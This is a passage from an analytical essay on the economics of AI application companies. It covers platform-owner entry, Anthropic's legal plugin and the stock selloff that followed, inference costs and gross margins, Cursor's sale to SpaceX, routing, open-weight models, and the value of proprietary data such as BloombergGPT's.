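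They then matched each product Amazon had started selling with a similar one it had not. The products Amazon sold had sales-rank numbers 57% lower, meaning they sold better, and their shipping cost $1.84 less on average. The original sellers were six percentage points more likely to have dropped the product. Compared with unaffected sellers, they also cut their total number of products on Amazon by 24%. Matching can't rule out hidden differences between the products, but a hidden factor would have to change the odds of Amazon's entry by at least 30% to explain away the product results. Shoppers seem to have benefited, while sellers had less reason to expand on Amazon.

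Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied what developers do before a platform owner enters their market. Google had entered 84% of the 31 app markets that Apple entered between 2007 and 2015. Wen and Zhu therefore treated Apple's entry into three of them (flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, which locks a device to one app) as a warning to Android developers that Google might follow. Compared with unaffected developers, threatened developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised their prices by 1.8%. They also updated their other apps 4% more and released 3–10% more new ones. Developers whose threatened apps were popular instead increased innovation on them by 7.8%.

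The evidence from Google Photos is more encouraging for developers. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, compared photography apps with other Android apps in the three months before and after Google released Photos in May 2015. They used release notes to identify major updates. In the published version, which covers 6,620 apps, Google's entry made major updates 9.6% more likely for photography apps. The researchers attribute this to publicity, which drew users to photography apps and gave developers more demand and feedback. Larger and more diversified developers gained the most.

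*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026), the largest comparison of separate entries, examines 22 of Apple's entries between 2016 and 2021, with similar apps in Google's store as the control group. About 22% fewer new apps appeared in the markets Apple entered, but existing apps did not leave at a detectably higher rate. Existing apps also moved from free to paid, mostly when Apple built a feature into the iPhone's operating system. The share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points in those cases but hardly changed when Apple released a separate app. Many markets showed no effect.

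These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Google's arrival could encourage owners of existing photography apps to update them while discouraging anyone from starting a new one. A three-month study would also catch the publicity around a launch but miss a slow decline in investment. The results may also differ because some apps competed more closely with the new product than others. In Leyden's results, apps that differed from Apple's product gained more ratings, a rough sign of demand, while its closest competitors gained little or even lost. The Google Photos findings are therefore little reassurance for an application company whose product closely resembles ChatGPT.

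AI differs from these platforms in ways that both help and hurt application companies. A seller needs Amazon to reach Amazon's shoppers, but a law firm can buy Harvey's software without visiting Anthropic's website, so a model developer has less control over who sees its competitors' products. On the other hand, Anthropic supplies some of its competitors with the most important part of their product, while Amazon didn't supply the goods its sellers sold. Easy switching between models helps application companies but also hurts them. Intel held back because its partners had invested in its technology, and a model developer has less reason to hold back for companies whose products can run on any model.

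### Legal software

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. One was for legal teams. Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders* lists contract review, sorting non-disclosure agreements, compliance work and standard replies among its tasks, all adapted to the customer's rules and tolerance for risk. These tasks cover nearly everything the imaginary contract reviewer offers for its $100 subscription. Anthropic said the plugin did not give legal advice and that licensed lawyers should review its analysis before relying on it. The plugins were also open source, so anyone could read and copy them. Anthropic didn't need to make money from them directly, because they gave companies another reason to pay for Claude.

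Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic unveils Claude legal plugin and causes market meltdown* describes a model supplier's move into applications as the important change. Anthropic followed the plugin with Claude for Legal in May 2026, and OpenAI also has a legal product.

Investors reacted to the plugin on 3 February. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that shares fell that day by 19.7% at LegalZoom, 14% at RELX, which owns LexisNexis, and about 13% at Wolters Kluwer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, was down nearly 18% at one point. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* gives its fall for the day as 16%. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell only 0.84%, so the wider market hardly explains these losses. A portfolio manager told Reuters that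 investors sometimes react before they have examined the news.

Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* describes Anthropic's plugin as more of a threat to Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal work than to its database. The company was relying on that software for growth, and legal customers brought in about half of its revenue.

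### What a share price can show

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future, so it can fall before any customers leave. Suppose a company is worth $100 if AI does it no harm and $50 if AI takes half its profits. If investors put the chance of harm at 10%, they should value it at $95. If a product launch makes them raise the chance to 40%, the value drops to $80, a 16% fall caused entirely by the change in their estimate. Thomson Reuters' shares fell by the same percentage, according to Morningstar's figures.

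Researchers use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from other influences on a share's price. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from its actual movement in the days around the news. On 3 February, Thomson Reuters fell 16% and the S&P 500 fell 0.84%. If the share normally moved one for one with the index, its "abnormal" return that day would be about −15%.

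This works well only if nothing else relevant happened at the same time, but a lot did. Software shares were already falling in mid-January after Anthropic released Cowork itself, according to Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters had lost about 22% in 2025. Two days after the big fall, OpenAI released a coding assistant that it said could also write documents and presentations, and Fortune (2026) reported that this put further pressure on software shares. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that the S&P 500's software and services companies lost $830 billion in a week that included six straight days of falls, and not all of that loss should be attributed to a legal plugin.

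The closest event study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), follows eight vendors of older business services, sixteen financial companies that rely on older systems, and seven software or infrastructure companies for comparison. It doesn't cover legal publishers. Around Anthropic's announcements on 24 February, trading in the vendors' shares was about twice its normal level, but so was trading in the comparison group, so investors were clearly paying attention, but not especially to the companies that AI was supposed to replace.

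A broader study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), looked at 29 major model releases. Shares whose prices had recently moved most closely with AI did better around those dates than shares whose prices had moved with it least. Investors therefore seem to treat new models as good news for some companies. This is weak evidence about application companies, because the study sorted shares by their past price movements rather than by what the companies sold, and most start-ups that sell AI applications have no publicly traded shares.

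*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which draws partly on software share prices, warns that they can't establish whether customers are replacing paid software with tools they build themselves. They also can't establish whether law firms are replacing it with Claude. Renewal rates and the prices existing customers pay would be much better evidence. Investors may also have been wrong about which companies were competing. Shares in FactSet, a financial data company, fell 10.5% on 3 February. Three weeks later, Anthropic released a plugin that it had built with FactSet, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026).

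## Model prices, access and margins

An application company can keep all its customers and still lose money on them. It pays the model developer for every request, so its costs grow with its sales. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem because it costs almost nothing to copy.

Gross margin measures what is left:

gross margin = (revenue − direct cost of providing the product) ÷ revenue.

Suppose a coding assistant costs $20 a month and each subscriber uses $15 of inference. That leaves the company $5, a margin of 25%, to pay its engineers and sales staff. Then it adopts a new model that works longer on each task and uses twice as many tokens, at the same price per token. Inference now costs $30 per subscriber and the margin is −50%. Subscribers may like the new model much more, but every 10,000 who join add $100,000 to the company's monthly loss.

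A flat price also attracts the heaviest users. If ten subscribers pay $20 each, and nine of them use $5 of inference each while the tenth uses $150, the company collects $200 and spends $195 on inference. It can limit usage or charge by the token, but then a competitor spending investors' money can offer the same product without limits.

Free trials cost AI application companies money before users pay anything. Kuse, an AI workspace for documents and files, was gaining more than 10,000 users a day in early 2026, and its founder, Wu Xiankun, was trying to slow that growth. *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (祝, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that each new user got trial credit worth several dollars, and that even paying users were expensive to serve. If the credit cost Kuse $3 a person, 10,000 new users a day would cost about $11 million a year, roughly the annual recurring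 revenue Wu had claimed in late 2025. Kuse has no outside investors to cover such losses, and it had to change its prices repeatedly to get its gross margin slightly above zero. Wu now thinks AI applications are basically reselling tokens, and that $10 million in revenue would be unremarkable for an online shop.

Large companies can afford to be more generous. Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, gives free users credits with a retail value of about 25 yuan a month, or 25 million yuan a month for a million daily users. The credits presumably cost Tencent less than that, but a start-up that buys its models from another company would struggle to match them.

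### Why cheaper tokens may not reduce the bill

A user's inference cost is the number of tokens used times the price per token, so it rises whenever usage grows faster than the price falls. The contract reviewer described earlier sent 100,000 tokens to Claude for each agreement, which cost 30 cents at March 2026 prices. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists a newer model, Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens instead of $3, so the same review would now cost 20 cents.

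But suppose the company has improved its product in the meantime. The product now compares each clause with past contracts and checks its own suggestions, so it sends the text twenty times instead of five. Each review uses 400,000 input tokens, which cost 80 cents. The cost of a review has almost tripled even though the price per token has fallen by a third. For a lawyer who reviews forty agreements a month and pays a $100 subscription, input charges have risen from $12 to $32. Prompt caching, a discount for resending the same text, would reduce these charges, but the text that the model writes costs extra.

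Customers may also want the strongest model rather than last year's model at a lower price. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for demanding work, costs $10 per million input tokens. Forty of the longer reviews would cost $160, more than the lawyer pays. The application company can stay with Sonnet, but it may have to switch if a competitor offers Fable and catches more bad clauses.

An application company also can't easily pass the cost on to its customers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies as entering a phase of "sticker shock" over their AI bills. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells some of that AI, told CNBC that concern about cost was the fairest criticism of AI so far.

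### What the margin figures count

Public figures on gross margins are scarce, and most reach the public second-hand. 祝 collects several of them:

| Company or group | Reported gross margin | With free users counted | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fast-growing AI companies | about 25% on average | not given | Bessemer, a venture capital firm |
| Perplexity (AI search), 2024 | about 60% | below zero | press report by The Information |
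| Cursor, quarter to January 2026 | −23% | about −31% | internal financial documents |
| AI video applications, 2026 | about 30% on paying users | almost none above zero, once marketing to creators is included | people in the industry |
| Office agents during rapid growth | −200% to 10% | not given | Kuse's founder |

Mature cloud software usually has a margin of around 70%, so all of these margins are low except Perplexity's published figure. Bessemer's average may not be typical of AI companies, because it studied ones that were growing unusually fast, many of them with close to $100 million in annual recurring revenue in their first year of sales. Companies often grow that fast by charging too little. A slower-growing company that sells a specialised product to hospitals might well have a higher margin. Bessemer also invests in AI companies, which gives it a reason to present their margins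 favourably, but the average it reported is low.

Perplexity's two gross margin figures differ because the company classed about $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development, which gross margin excludes. For $33 million to turn a 60% margin negative, revenue must have been below $55 million. There is a reasonable argument for excluding the cost of free users, since free trials are similar to a shop's free samples, which count as marketing. But a company spends the same money either way, and classing it outside the cost of revenue can make its margin look much better.

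Free users account for only about eight percentage points of Cursor's negative margin, so the company was losing money on paying customers too.

A high margin does not necessarily protect an application company. In 2023, a Chinese tool for writing university theses charged about 70 yuan for a thesis that cost a fraction of one yuan to generate. The founder told 祝 that the company took in about 10 million yuan that year and kept half as net profit. Growth stopped in 2024, when students were getting other ways to produce long texts. By 2025 the chatbots Kimi and DeepSeek could write theses more cheaply or for free, and the company's revenue fell to zero.

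### Cursor and its supplier

Four MIT classmates founded Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in 2022 and launched Cursor in March 2023. 鲍's history of the company, *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, gives its revenue as about $770 million for the year to January 2026, up from $32 million the year before. By mid-2026, its reported annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, was $2.7 billion.

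In the last quarter of that financial year the gross margin was −23%, so each dollar of sales cost $1.23 to provide. This figure is important but weakly sourced. 祝 attributes it to Cursor's internal financial documents without explaining who obtained them or how Cursor defined its costs. It fits with what Cursor did next, but it is unaudited.

Much of the cost was for Anthropic's models. 鲍 relays a press report in which an unnamed employee estimated that Cursor had once provided 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the accounts. Cursor's own revenue was $32 million in the year to January 2025. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two largest customers, which the company did not name, each accounted for 12% of its revenue in calendar year 2025. If Cursor's share was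 ever as high as the employee estimated, it can't have stayed there for long. Cursor may still have been one of the two customers, since 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue comes to about $550 million.

Anthropic launched Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. According to 鲍, Anthropic's executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that the product was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. A year later Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor, and developers were saying on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and switched to Claude Code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the same revenue figure and puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%.

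Anthropic had a large cost advantage over application companies. *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents of cost for each dollar of revenue. At this ratio, the $30 of tokens in the coding example would cost Anthropic about $4.40. If Anthropic included them in a $20 subscription, it would have more than $15 left, while an application company that paid the full price would lose $10.

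The ratio is an average over all of Anthropic's products, and it leaves out the $9.7 billion the company spent on computing for research in the same six months. But Anthropic has to pay for that research however many programmers subscribe. Big customers such as Cursor may also pay less than the list price, although The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought. A price war between developers would close the gap between the price of tokens and the cost of serving them, but the gap was still wide in the first half of 2026.

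On 5 January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent all-staff meeting and said the company had to build its own models. Cursor based these models, called Composer, on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5, released in May, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from Kimi. A Cursor engineer reported very positive feedback from developers about Composer's speed and low price.

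Training and running such models takes a lot of chips, which Cursor didn't have but SpaceX did, because it had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. On 21 April the two companies announced a partnership under which SpaceX would either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. The $10 billion would have been $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in free computing, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, cited by 鲍. In June SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor, and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the sale was complete.

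### What the $60 billion paid for

Cursor's investors have good reason to call the sale a success. They had invested more than $3 billion since its launch, according to *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (Deutscher, 2026), and the sale price was about 22 times annualised revenue. Other investors may also have valued Cursor this highly. Before the partnership, it was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation above $50 billion, with Nvidia expected to take part. However, 鲍 describes Cursor as repeatedly struggling to raise money, and a valuation under discussion is weaker evidence than a completed deal.

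The price also reflects what Cursor was worth to SpaceX in particular. SpaceX's model, Grok, lagged behind its rivals at writing code (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and Cursor came with more than a million daily users who write code for a living. SpaceX also paid entirely in its own shares, which it had begun selling to the public only days before it signed the deal. A buyer with a good coding model and only cash to offer might have paid much less.

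Cursor gave computing power as its reason for selling. Its announcement promised access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world and models that are "more economical to run". Companies tend to describe their own sales favorably, but with a margin of −23%, Cursor would be expected to want cheaper models.

Cursor built something that a model developer would pay $60 billion for, and its founders and investors captured a lot of that value. Whether it had a moat is much less clear. Cursor reportedly lost money on its sales while it bought models from a competitor, though Composer may have been fixing that. Gross margins for the months after Composer 2.5 came out would show whether Cursor could have supported itself, if the free computing from SpaceX were counted at its market price.

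### Losing access to a model

A supplier can also stop selling. In 2025 Anthropic cut access to its models for Windsurf, another AI coding start-up, while Windsurf was in talks to be sold. 鲍 writes that this later added to the alarm among Cursor's managers. Windsurf's product hadn't become worse, but a supplier may not want to help a company that could soon belong to a competitor.

The damage from losing access to a model depends on how good the next-best model is. Suppose an application completes 85% of tasks with Claude, and Claude used directly completes 80%. If each completed task is worth $4 to the customer, the application is worth $20 more per 100 tasks than Claude used directly. Anthropic then cuts off the application's access, and it completes only 78% with another developer's model. The application still has its harness and its customers, but those customers would now do better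 with Claude alone.

Cursor lost OpenAI as a supplier because of its sale to SpaceX. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company would wind down its contract with Cursor and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most that the contract provided, but would not supply any new models in the meantime. It said that Musk's companies had broken its terms before and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to end the contract, because it sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor.

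Cursor was better prepared for this than Windsurf had been, because it already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). But one attraction of an independent editor is that programmers can choose among every developer's models in one place. Cursor put some of that choice at risk by joining a model developer to get cheaper computing.

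### Sending requests to cheaper models

The quickest way to cut an inference bill is routing, or sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. At the prices Sacra lists, Sonnet 5.5 costs a fifth as much as Fable 5.1 for both input and output. Suppose the coding assistant spends $15 per subscriber on Fable and finds that Sonnet can do 80% of the work. The bill falls to $3 for Fable plus $2.40 for Sonnet. If one in twenty of Sonnet's tasks fails and Fable has to repeat it, the repeats add 60 cents, bringing the total to $6. The margin on a $20 subscription rises from 25% to 70%.

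To do this, the company needs its own tests of which model can handle which task, and must rerun them whenever a new model comes out. It also has to adapt its harness to several models and detect when the cheap model has failed. This takes substantial effort, but a small team can manage it.

Routing isn't a moat, because competitors can do it too. If two similar coding assistants both cut their costs from $15 to $6, each earns $14 per subscriber until they start undercutting each other, and then subscribers get most of the saving. Routing is still worth doing. A company that doesn't do it still has costs of $15 when the subscription price falls below that, so it loses money on each subscriber. Routing also protects a company's margin against its suppliers, because if one raises its prices, the company can switch to another.

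Customers can also switch to cheaper models without an application company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes reports that some customers were already choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model in August.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model can be cheaper still. In the March 2026 prices quoted earlier, Qwen cost one-thirtieth as much per input token as Claude. Using an open-weight model also solves part of Windsurf's problem, because nobody can take back a model that a company has already downloaded, although the developer might not release the next one.

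To use an open model, the application company must either run it itself, and pay for machines that sit idle at night, or rent it from a specialist. Fireworks, for example, runs Kimi K3 on American servers and doesn't keep customers' data, according to Sacra. The larger cost may be mistakes. With the earlier figures for legal work, where each failure costs $20, an open model that succeeds 80% of the time would lose the customer $80 over 100 reviews, while Claude at 88% would earn $112. Saving 29 cents a review on tokens would make up only $29 of that $192 difference. On easy tasks where the two models do equally well, the token saving adds to the application company's margin.

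Companies that never switch can benefit too. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models limit what other developers can charge even without winning market share. This is plausible, since customers won't pay a large premium for long when a nearly equal model is free. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. But OpenAI was also cutting its prices aggressively, so open-weight models may not be the main cause of the cuts. Lower prices also help every application company that buys from Anthropic, including direct competitors of the one that threatened to leave.

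### Training a specialised model

Cursor trained an open-weight model for its own purposes. According to Deutscher, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic training tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version, and SpaceX reportedly lent the company tens of thousands of graphics cards.

Such spending makes sense only for a company with a lot of users. Suppose training costs $60 million a year and lowers the cost of inference from $15 to $5 per subscriber per month. The company saves $120 a year per subscriber, so it breaks even at 500,000 subscribers. With 50,000, it would save $6 million on inference and end up $54 million worse off. A small competitor can copy a routing system in a few months but can't copy this training, so the training is something of a barrier. The company has to keep training to maintain it, though. If next year's open-weight model does as well without the extra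 training, competitors get the same benefit for free. The barrier also doesn't keep out Anthropic or OpenAI, which have more computing power than any application company.

A cheaper alternative is to pay a developer to fine-tune the developer's model on the application company's data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses this arrangement with a mathematical model of one developer and two competing application companies. Each company cleans its data at its own expense and uploads it. The developer charges a fine-tuning fee based on the amount of data, then keeps the finished model on its own machines and charges an inference fee for each use. The company gets a better product, but it never receives a copy of the fine-tuned model and so can't take it to another supplier.

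Their most surprising result is that when computing gets cheaper, consumers and the developer gain, but the application companies' profits may fall. A simplified example, with numbers that are not from their model, shows how this can happen. Two contract reviewers each earn $5 million. If one fine-tunes its model and the other doesn't, $1.5 million of profit moves to the one with the better product. If fine-tuning costs $2 million, neither does it. If the price falls to $1 million, each does better by fine-tuning, whatever the other does, so both pay the developer for it. Neither gains customers from the other, and each now earns $4 million.

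Qian and colleagues find that policies that make application companies compete harder on quality always lower their profits and raise the model developer's, while policies that make them compete harder on price can do the reverse. Lower prices reduce the return on a better product, so companies have less reason to pay for fine-tuning. These results assume a single developer. If three developers sold similar models, an application company could bargain over fees before uploading any data.

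### How much Anthropic depends on its customers

Anthropic depends on its customers too. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Besides the two customers with 12% each, it disclosed that 47% of its 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which offer Claude to their own cloud customers. The cloud companies' share was 48% from January to September 2026. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in those nine months, and the five largest together made up about 25%. Anthropic told investors it expects to keep earning much of its revenue from a limited number of customers.

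Many of Anthropic's customers can leave quickly. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges, and Herrera and Kahn report that its contracts often let customers cut back or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter alone. Anthropic's own commitments for computing and leases were about $895 billion, according to Sacra. To narrow the gap between its customers' commitments and its own, Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. An application company that accepts gets a better margin but gives up some of its freedom to switch to another provider.

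Large customers have influence in this position. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reports that both companies are among Anthropic's biggest corporate customers and are trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. SpaceX, which owns Cursor, has influence as a supplier. In a passage from its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore retaliate if Anthropic ever treated Cursor as it treated Windsurf.

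An ordinary application company does not have this leverage. One that pays Anthropic $20 million a year provides about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even a very large customer may not be able to deter a model developer from competing with it. A customer that provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 paid about $550 million, while Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Anthropic would have gained revenue overall even if it had lost that customer.

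Spellbook, which sells AI contract review and used Anthropic's models, is a smaller example. After Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. But OpenAI has a legal product too, so Spellbook still buys from a competitor.

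## Proprietary data

Spellbook and OpenAI can run the same model on the same contract, so Spellbook needs something that OpenAI lacks. Many founders in this position point to their data, but the economists Hagiu and Wright write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that "in most instances people grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers."

### A library, customers' files and a log of corrections

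A company that sells a contract-review product could mean three different things by "our data". The first is a collection that only the company can use, such as ten thousand negotiated clauses with a lawyer's notes on each. The second is the agreements and standard terms that its customers upload. The third is a log of how lawyers respond to the product's suggestions, including which warnings they dismiss and which clauses they rewrite.

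The company owns its lawyers' notes and can use them for every customer without asking permission. Whether a rival can recreate the collection depends on what is in it. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, trained software to spot shoplifters with 100,000 hours of surveillance video, but Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that other start-ups can get similar footage fairly easily. Statutes and court rulings are public, although sorting and annotating decades of them is expensive. A rival can't go back and record last year's private negotiations, but someone who recorded them at the time may be willing to sell a copy.

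Uploaded contracts belong to the customer, who can give a rival a copy at any time, although the rival can't buy them from the application company. The application company may also be unable to use one customer's contracts to improve the product for others. Bloomberg, for instance, sells an AI assistant called ASKB on its financial data terminal. According to A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap*, customers must opt in before ASKB can use their own content. Bloomberg may then use that content to evaluate and develop the product, but it needs further consent to train generative models to summarise or reproduce it. Thomson Reuters says it doesn't train its own model on customer data.

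Nobody sells the log of corrections, and a rival would need similar customers doing similar work to build one. It is less clear who owns the log. A lawyer's rewrite of a liability clause records a mistake by the product, but it also reveals what the lawyer's employer is willing to accept. A contract might let the application company count dismissed warnings across all its customers but forbid it to reuse the customers' wording. The company could then learn that its product flags too many harmless clauses, but not how to write better ones. Copy.ai could train models on the advertisements its users kept, but those were meant for the public, unlike contract negotiations.

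*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that market power comes less from accumulating data than from controlling how new data are generated and who can access them. Its main example is Google Search. An application that hundreds of lawyers correct every day has a small version of this advantage, but OpenAI and Anthropic have far more users to learn from, so the application company has to hope that its data fit the job better. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, which argues against pre-emptive regulation of AI data, supports this hope. It claims that the right kind of data matters more than vast amounts of user data.

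### When learning from customers produces a lasting lead

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, analyse companies that use customer data to improve a product, which attracts more customers and so more data. In their mathematical model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in one period after another. Each offers

value to the customer = standalone value + *f*(*N*),

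where *N* is the number of periods in which the company has already won the customers, and *f* is the value of what it has learned from them. A company may sell below cost for a while because the data it gains will improve its product later.

The incumbent's data lead is a weighted average of its advantage in learning now and in every future period:

lead = (1 − *δ*) × [*d*₀ + *δd*₁ + *δ*²*d*₂ + …].

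*d*₀ is the incumbent's *f* minus the entrant's today. The later terms, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, compare what each company would know by then if it had won every period from now on. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar received next period. The entrant wins if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least this lead. Whoever wins the first period also wins all the later ones, because only the winner keeps learning.

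Future learning can therefore outweigh the data a company already has, so an entrant with a better algorithm and patient investors can beat an incumbent with more data. Suppose the incumbent has nothing left to learn, and its data add $10 to its product's value for each customer. The entrant's data add nothing this year, but would add $5 next year, $10 the year after and $15 from then on. The two products are otherwise equal. If *δ* is 0.9, the entrant's weighted average is about $12.20, so it takes the market by selling below cost at first. If *δ* is 0.5, its average is only about $4.40, and the incumbent keeps the market.

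It also matters whether lessons from one customer help others. If the contract reviewer learns that one employer never accepts unlimited liability, it will do better only on that employer's future agreements. But every customer benefits if it learns that suppliers often hide price rises in appendices.

Hagiu and Wright find that the same company wins whether products learn across customers or only about each customer, but that it earns more when it learns across customers. When a product learns only about each customer, every purchase makes it harder for that customer to leave. Customers who foresee this will sign up only if the price is low enough to make up for it. This kind of learning also doesn't help attract new customers, because both companies know equally little about them. A confidentiality clause that stops an application company from learning across customers therefore removes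 the more profitable kind of learning, though the company can still become harder to leave.

These results assume a simple market, in which two companies and all their customers are fully informed and the winner sells to everyone. Real buyers of contract software know much less about which product will be better in three years. But the model shows why "we have more data" is an incomplete argument, since a company also has to keep learning useful things from new data.

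### What a model upgrade does to a data lead

New data usually help less as a company collects more. Suppose the contract reviewer halves its error rate whenever it has ten times as many corrected reviews to learn from:

| Corrected reviews | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% |

The leader has 100,000 reviews and makes errors on 5% of contracts. A follower with 10,000 reviews makes errors on 10%. If each collects another 90,000, the follower's error rate falls to 5% and the leader's to about 4.1%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to less than one.

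Suppose a new model halves both error rates before either company collects more data. The leader's rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the follower's from 10% to 5%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5. The leader still has ten times the data and makes half as many errors as the follower, but customers pay for the errors they avoid. In the earlier legal example, a successful review was worth $4 and a failure cost $20, so avoiding one failure is worth $24. For a lawyer who reviews forty agreements a month, the leader's advantage falls from two errors, worth $48, to one, worth $24.

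An upgrade could instead lower both error rates by the same number of points. If it took three points off each, they would fall to 2% and 7%, and the gap would still be five points. This matches Hagiu and Wright's finding that adding the same amount to the value of both companies' learning leaves the lead unchanged. However, error rates can't fall below zero, so the leader will eventually be unable to improve by as much as its rival. The worst upgrade for the leader is one that fixes the mistakes its product had already learned to avoid from its data.

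Speech recognition went through such a change. People used to train Nuance's Dragon software to recognise their voices, and it became more accurate with use. Then researchers developed general systems that needed little or no training on a new speaker. Hagiu and Wright write that many companies could then offer automatic transcription.

A smaller gap can still be worth a lot if only the leader is good enough for some new use. Suppose an employer will let software approve routine contracts without a lawyer only if its error rate is below 3%. Neither product qualifies before the upgrade. The upgrade cuts the leader's error rate to 2.5% and the follower's to 5%, so the leader can charge for work that the follower can't do. The next upgrade cuts the rates to 1.25% and 2.5%, so both products qualify and the leader loses this advantage. Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about driver-assistance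 systems, where the last fraction of a percentage point of accuracy is extremely valuable because lives depend on it.

### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 Bloomberg published the best-known test of whether a company with good data should train its own model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of financial and general text. The dataset contained 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens from public datasets.

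Bloomberg had spent years collecting and cleaning the financial documents, and some of them were private, but a model developer could have found much of the same material elsewhere. Web pages made up 42% of the whole training set, while Bloomberg's own news and analysis made up 0.7%.

A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared Bloomberg's published scores with those of newer general models. They also included small models and an older statistical method that other researchers had trained for a single task. These are the scores out of 100 on the five tests with a BloombergGPT result:

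| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | System trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment in news and microblogs | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about company finances | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by up to about 35 points. BloombergGPT found names in financial agreements more accurately than GPT-4 did, but so did GPT-NeoX, an older general model.

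The data helped at first. BloombergGPT beat BLOOM, a general model with more than three times as many parameters, on all five tests. GPT-4 then overtook it without special training in finance. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger, so the comparison can't show how much a model of GPT-4's size would have gained from Bloomberg's documents. But Bloomberg had to choose between training a model it could afford and paying to use one like GPT-4, which did better on most of these tasks.

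The last column is more encouraging for companies with data. A few thousand labeled examples could be more useful than 363 billion tokens of financial text, provided they closely matched the task. The statistical method scored 83 at finding names after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on general text.

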